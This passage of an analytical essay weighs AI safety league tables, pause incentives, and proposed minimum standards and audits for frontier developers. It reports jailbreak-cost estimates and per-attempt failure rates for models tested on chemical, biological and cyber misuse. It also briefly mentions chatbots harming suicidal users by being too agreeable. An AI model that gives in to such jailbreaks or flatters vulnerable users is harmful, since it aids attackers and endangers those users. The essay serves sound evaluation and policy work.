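A pause is different. Suppose it costs the developer 2 if all its serious rivals pause as well, but 10 if even one of them continues and takes its customers. If P is the chance that all of them pause, the expected cost is

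2 × P + 10 × (1 − P) = 10 − 8P.

This is less than 3 only if P is above 0.875. If four serious rivals decide independently, each would have to be about 97% likely to pause. If one of them has made clear that it won't, P is zero and the developer loses 7 by pausing. Doubling the value of reputation to 6 would not change its decision.

So a single holdout can undo a league table's effect on pauses without undoing its effect on easier improvements. This fits the survey record, in which Meta gave no real answers in the first three editions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began to answer during that time. It is too early to know whether xAI's silence will discourage other companies from answering, because they were replying to the same survey at the time.

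The effect also depends on which company ignores its grade. Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, so a rival far behind in capability does not release it from the promise, however bad that rival's safety grade. DeepSeek had no top-ten model in April 2026, so its indifference alone would not have given Anthropic a reason to hurry, though an equally careless company with a model as good as Anthropic's would have. FLI's grades don't measure capability, so readers can't use them to tell which holdouts are dangerous in this way.

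### Is it enough to move some companies?

Pessimists argue that the race to build more capable models will always outweigh reputation when the two conflict. The pause pledges are good evidence for this view. FLI's reviewers concluded that making pledges conditional on competitors encourages a race to the bottom, and Axios described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. According to Fortune, Tegmark blames the poor results on a lack of regulation.

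A league table may still reduce harm if some developers ignore it, but this depends on the kind of harm. A developer can improve its own chatbot so that it doesn't encourage users to harm themselves, and a careless rival does not cancel the benefit. The same is true of accidents inside a company. Suppose each of nine developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%. If five of them halve their risk and the other four do nothing, the chance falls to 6.3%.

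A developer that ignores its grade matters more when the risk is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every model and use the one that refuses least. If the most permissive model is as capable as the others, eight careful developers may achieve very little. If it is weaker, they can still gain time, which would be valuable if governments used it to prepare. This is also why OpenAI and Anthropic want to compare their own risks with those that already exist. The comparison is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer makes it, each can justify continuing by pointing to the others.

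Another reply is that a visible laggard strengthens the case for law. A legislator who hears that companies can regulate themselves can point to xAI's F. A developer that has already paid for safety work also has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits. It has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, saying that states needed a "common baseline".

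But the industry as a whole is not asking for stricter law. A trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed the Illinois bill. Leading the Future, a political group co-founded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, over six times Anthropic's donation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. FLI's record doesn't connect any of these positions to a rival's poor grade, so the idea that laggards help produce laws remains plausible but unproven.

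There is better evidence that laws can influence companies that ignore league tables. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have never answered the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but in December 2025 FLI said that China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese developers stronger accountability on some indicators than their Western counterparts. SB 53 could similarly make xAI more accountable. It requires large developers to publish how they review risks before releasing a model, and FLI's reviewers found that xAI's framework does not identify who decides whether to release one.

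## What does a high rank mean when every company fails?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave nine developers a total of 54 domain grades. They awarded no As, six Bs (counting B+ and B-) and 18 Fs.

| Domain | Best grade | Middle grade of the nine | Number of Fs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | D- | 4 |
| Current Harms | B- | C- | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | D | 2 |
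| Existential Safety | D+ | F | 6 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | D- | 4 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | D | 0 |

The developers do worst at planning for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. In this category, Existential Safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. FLI writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but suggests a best grade one step above the actual D+. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers still placed these three above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers.

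### Two other sets of marks

Scores were also low when Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI, ranging from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored one point below Anthropic. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best version of every practice that any of the twelve had adopted.

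| Part of the framework | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

Even this imaginary company scores only 54%, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and 10% or less for looking for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet.

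These scores date from 2025. For Anthropic, they cover the policy it adopted that May and replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a rater has a conflict of interest when it scores a policy it helped to write.

Companies did better when researchers tested them against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple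 lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got zero. Some of those zeros may be undeserved, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its most valuable files. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights was less relevant to them.

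OpenAI therefore scores 83%, 33% or a C, depending on who is marking. These results don't contradict one another, because OpenAI could show that it had kept most of a list of rather vague promises even though its framework lacks most of what SaferAI would expect from an industry such as nuclear power.

### Rising without improving

Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth place to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 0.87 and its grade stayed at D-. If the other seven companies had kept their December scores, Alibaba Cloud would still have been eighth, with only Mistral below it.

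A company's rank also depends on the table. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. FLI ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, and AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Anthropic leads FLI's and SaferAI's tables, while OpenAI leads on the White House commitments. With enough tables, several companies can each advertise a first place without an adequate score.

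### What first place is worth

One of FLI's reviewers accused developers of "safety-washing", or "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The grades give this some support. Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI overall, but both got a D+ for Existential Safety. By FLI's assessment, a customer who chooses Anthropic for its rank gets a supplier that discloses more and has better governance, but not a clearly better plan for the danger that worries FLI most.

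A customer who is going to buy a model anyway may still be right to go by rank, because they only need to know which supplier is better. A legislator deciding whether the industry can regulate itself needs the absolute grades to tell whether any supplier is good enough.

First place could also do some good by motivating a company to defend its lead. GSK thought even second place in the Access to Medicine Index was worth advertising, and a developer that had told its customers it was the safest would presumably not want to lose that position. But the leader only has to stay ahead of its nearest rival. Anthropic could drop a full letter in two domains, losing about 0.33 points, and still come first if OpenAI's score didn't change. It could drop further if OpenAI's score also fell. A company with a comfortable lead might even deliberately do less, as companies did when they cut their giving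 after KLD rated them generous.

First place is probably a weak incentive while the gap is this wide, unless Anthropic's executives care more about reaching a B than about beating OpenAI.

### Shame and excuses

When every company fails, the embarrassment falls on the whole industry. That may help people who want new laws, because no company can cite itself as proof that self-regulation works. But shared failure also spreads the blame, so an executive whose company got a D can tell the board that the best developer in the world only managed a C+ and that nobody could satisfy such examiners.

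Whether this is a fair excuse depends on the practice, and SaferAI's combined scores help show where it applies. A company that adopted all the governance practices already in use somewhere would score 75%, yet the median company scores 20%. Most companies therefore lack practices that a competitor has already written into its policy, so they can't fairly call these standards unreachable. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for involving internal auditors.

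The excuse is better for risk analysis, where the combined score is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods it requires may still be under development. A developer with no numerical limit on acceptable risk can say that nobody knows how to calculate one for AI. But SaferAI would also give credit for a limit stated in words, such as a description of an outcome the company would not accept, and the companies still scored poorly.

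FLI's domain grades are too broad to show this distinction. Anthropic has the best or joint-best grade in all six domains, so a company that combined the best grade from each would get Anthropic's C+. The grades therefore don't show whether Anthropic could improve by copying its rivals. On SaferAI's 65 criteria, it could have raised its score from 34% to 54% by doing so.

### Whose standard is it?

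Developers can also object that the reviewers are using the wrong criteria. The Future of Life Institute conceded part of this in July 2025, when it gave failing grades to two Chinese companies. It noted then that it was scoring them on norms such as self-governance, which are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". A year later it still criticised all three Chinese developers for leaving existential safety to the government, which it called "complete passivity", though a Chinese executive might call it obeying the regulator.

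Some of the criticism also rests on disputed scientific opinions. One reviewer argued that developers should not rely mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer also rejected alignment as the main strategy, because chatbots have harmed suicidal users by being too agreeable, not by pursuing aims of their own. Many researchers would disagree with both judgements, and a panel with more of them might have given the same evidence higher grades.

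One way to test how much this matters is to remove Existential Safety, probably the most disputed domain, and average the other five. Anthropic's D+ could stand for any score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so its new average would lie between

(6 × 2.66 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.85 and (6 × 2.66 − 1.3) ÷ 5 = 2.93.

That is a B-. OpenAI would get a C+, no other company would get more than a C, and the top four would stay in the same order. So the companies' poor results do not depend on the panel's views on superintelligence.

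SaferAI's standard has a different weakness. It comes from industries that spent decades learning from their accidents, and Stelling and colleagues themselves call it "aspirational". A developer could argue that it is unfair to hold such a young field to that standard. Stelling and colleagues answer that some AI disasters could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from them. Readers who think such disasters are far-fetched will find the low scores less alarming.

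The White House commitments are the hardest standard for companies to dismiss, because the companies agreed to them. The average score of 53% means that many companies could not publicly show that they had done what they promised. But the leader did fairly well on this standard, so the claim that every company fails depends on the reviewers' view of what developers should do. There is firmer evidence that most companies fall short of their own commitments.

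### A floor built from rivals' defences

A floor is a minimum standard that every company must meet, whatever its rank. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a ranking and a proposed floor together in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group tested the safeguards meant to stop four models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, or way past the safeguards.

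| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No reliable jailbreak found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No reliable jailbreak found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. FAR.AI says much the same about its own work, which tested a sample of known attacks. A model that withstood them all could still fail against others. This caveat weakens the good results more than the bad ones, because a model that failed was vulnerable to at least one known attack.

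The proposed floor, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, sets out the attacks that a leading model should withstand. Google DeepMind and xAI can't call it unreachable, because FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that their competitors already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard of any model they buy, or use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

All four developers could pass, and their order would then matter much less. Judging them this way makes sense for deliberate misuse, because one poorly safeguarded model can defeat the other developers' precautions.

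Developers have released newer models since July, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes two from November. In tests that sought help with chemical weapons, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of failing on a single attempt, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's method differs from FAR.AI's, so these figures don't show whether Google DeepMind now meets the floor.

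They do show why a better rank may not be good enough. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰ = 25%

for the better model and 69% for the other. Real attempts are not independent, and developers can block users who keep trying, so these are only rough illustrations. But an official who wanted the risk below 1% would reject both models.

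### What a floor can't do

A minimum standard based on existing practice cannot require anything that no company does yet. If a government required at least a D in every domain of FLI's July 2026 assessment, 26 of the 54 grades would be too low, none of them belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If it required a C-, each of those three would fail only in Existential Safety. The best grade in that domain is a D+, so copying the best company would not be enough, and someone would have to decide, without an existing example, what developers should do.

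A fixed minimum standard also gives a company no reason to do more once it has passed. FAR.AI intends to raise its standard as attacks and defences change, which could push companies to keep improving. Raising it would also give the leaders some influence over their competitors' costs, because a defence that one developer adopts may later be required of all, and a rich developer might welcome that. But if the leaders stopped adding defences, a standard based on what they do would stop rising too.

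Developers themselves have taken a small step towards a common measure. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they let a user do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles the scale security researchers use for software flaws. It would let companies and critics describe a failure in the same terms, though somebody would still have to decide which failures are unacceptable.

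### Auditors by the end of the year

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given the leading American developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This is closer to a minimum standard than anything a league table has produced, because it applies equally to xAI, which was graded F, and Anthropic, which was graded C+.

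It also addresses the lack of audits, which competition for rank had not fixed. FLI's reviewers wrote in July that Anthropic, which they had ranked first, had "no independent audit" of its risk assessments, and that Google DeepMind, which they had ranked third, had "no formal audit".

The deadline has no legal force, however. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the task force's chairs agreed on it with company leaders as part of a "nonbinding accord". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, four of the nine developers FLI grades, did not. None of those four has published a safety framework, so the minimum standard doesn't cover the companies whose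 grades suggest they need it most.

Wang and colleagues blame the poor record of the 2023 commitments partly on vague wording and partly on the lack of any way to monitor what companies did. The new deadline makes this promise less vague, since by January each company will either have hired an auditor or not. It is harder to check whether the auditor can do anything useful. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they may choose their auditors before settling the standards.

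Auditors may also lack independence. FLI found that payments from developers already compromise some outside testing of models. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can earn credit for promising an audit and then pick an auditor without enough expertise or independence. A government could reduce this problem by approving the auditors or publishing their findings.

Legal penalties don't automatically create a high minimum standard either. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. For example, a company that writes that it "may consider" a pause has committed to little that it could violate. SaferAI marks down such language, so its ratings could counter the incentive to be vague if the company cares about them.

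Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the first two, a developer could not get a model released just by showing that its rivals' models were worse. But Congress has passed none of the bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, more than twice the time between FLI's last two editions.
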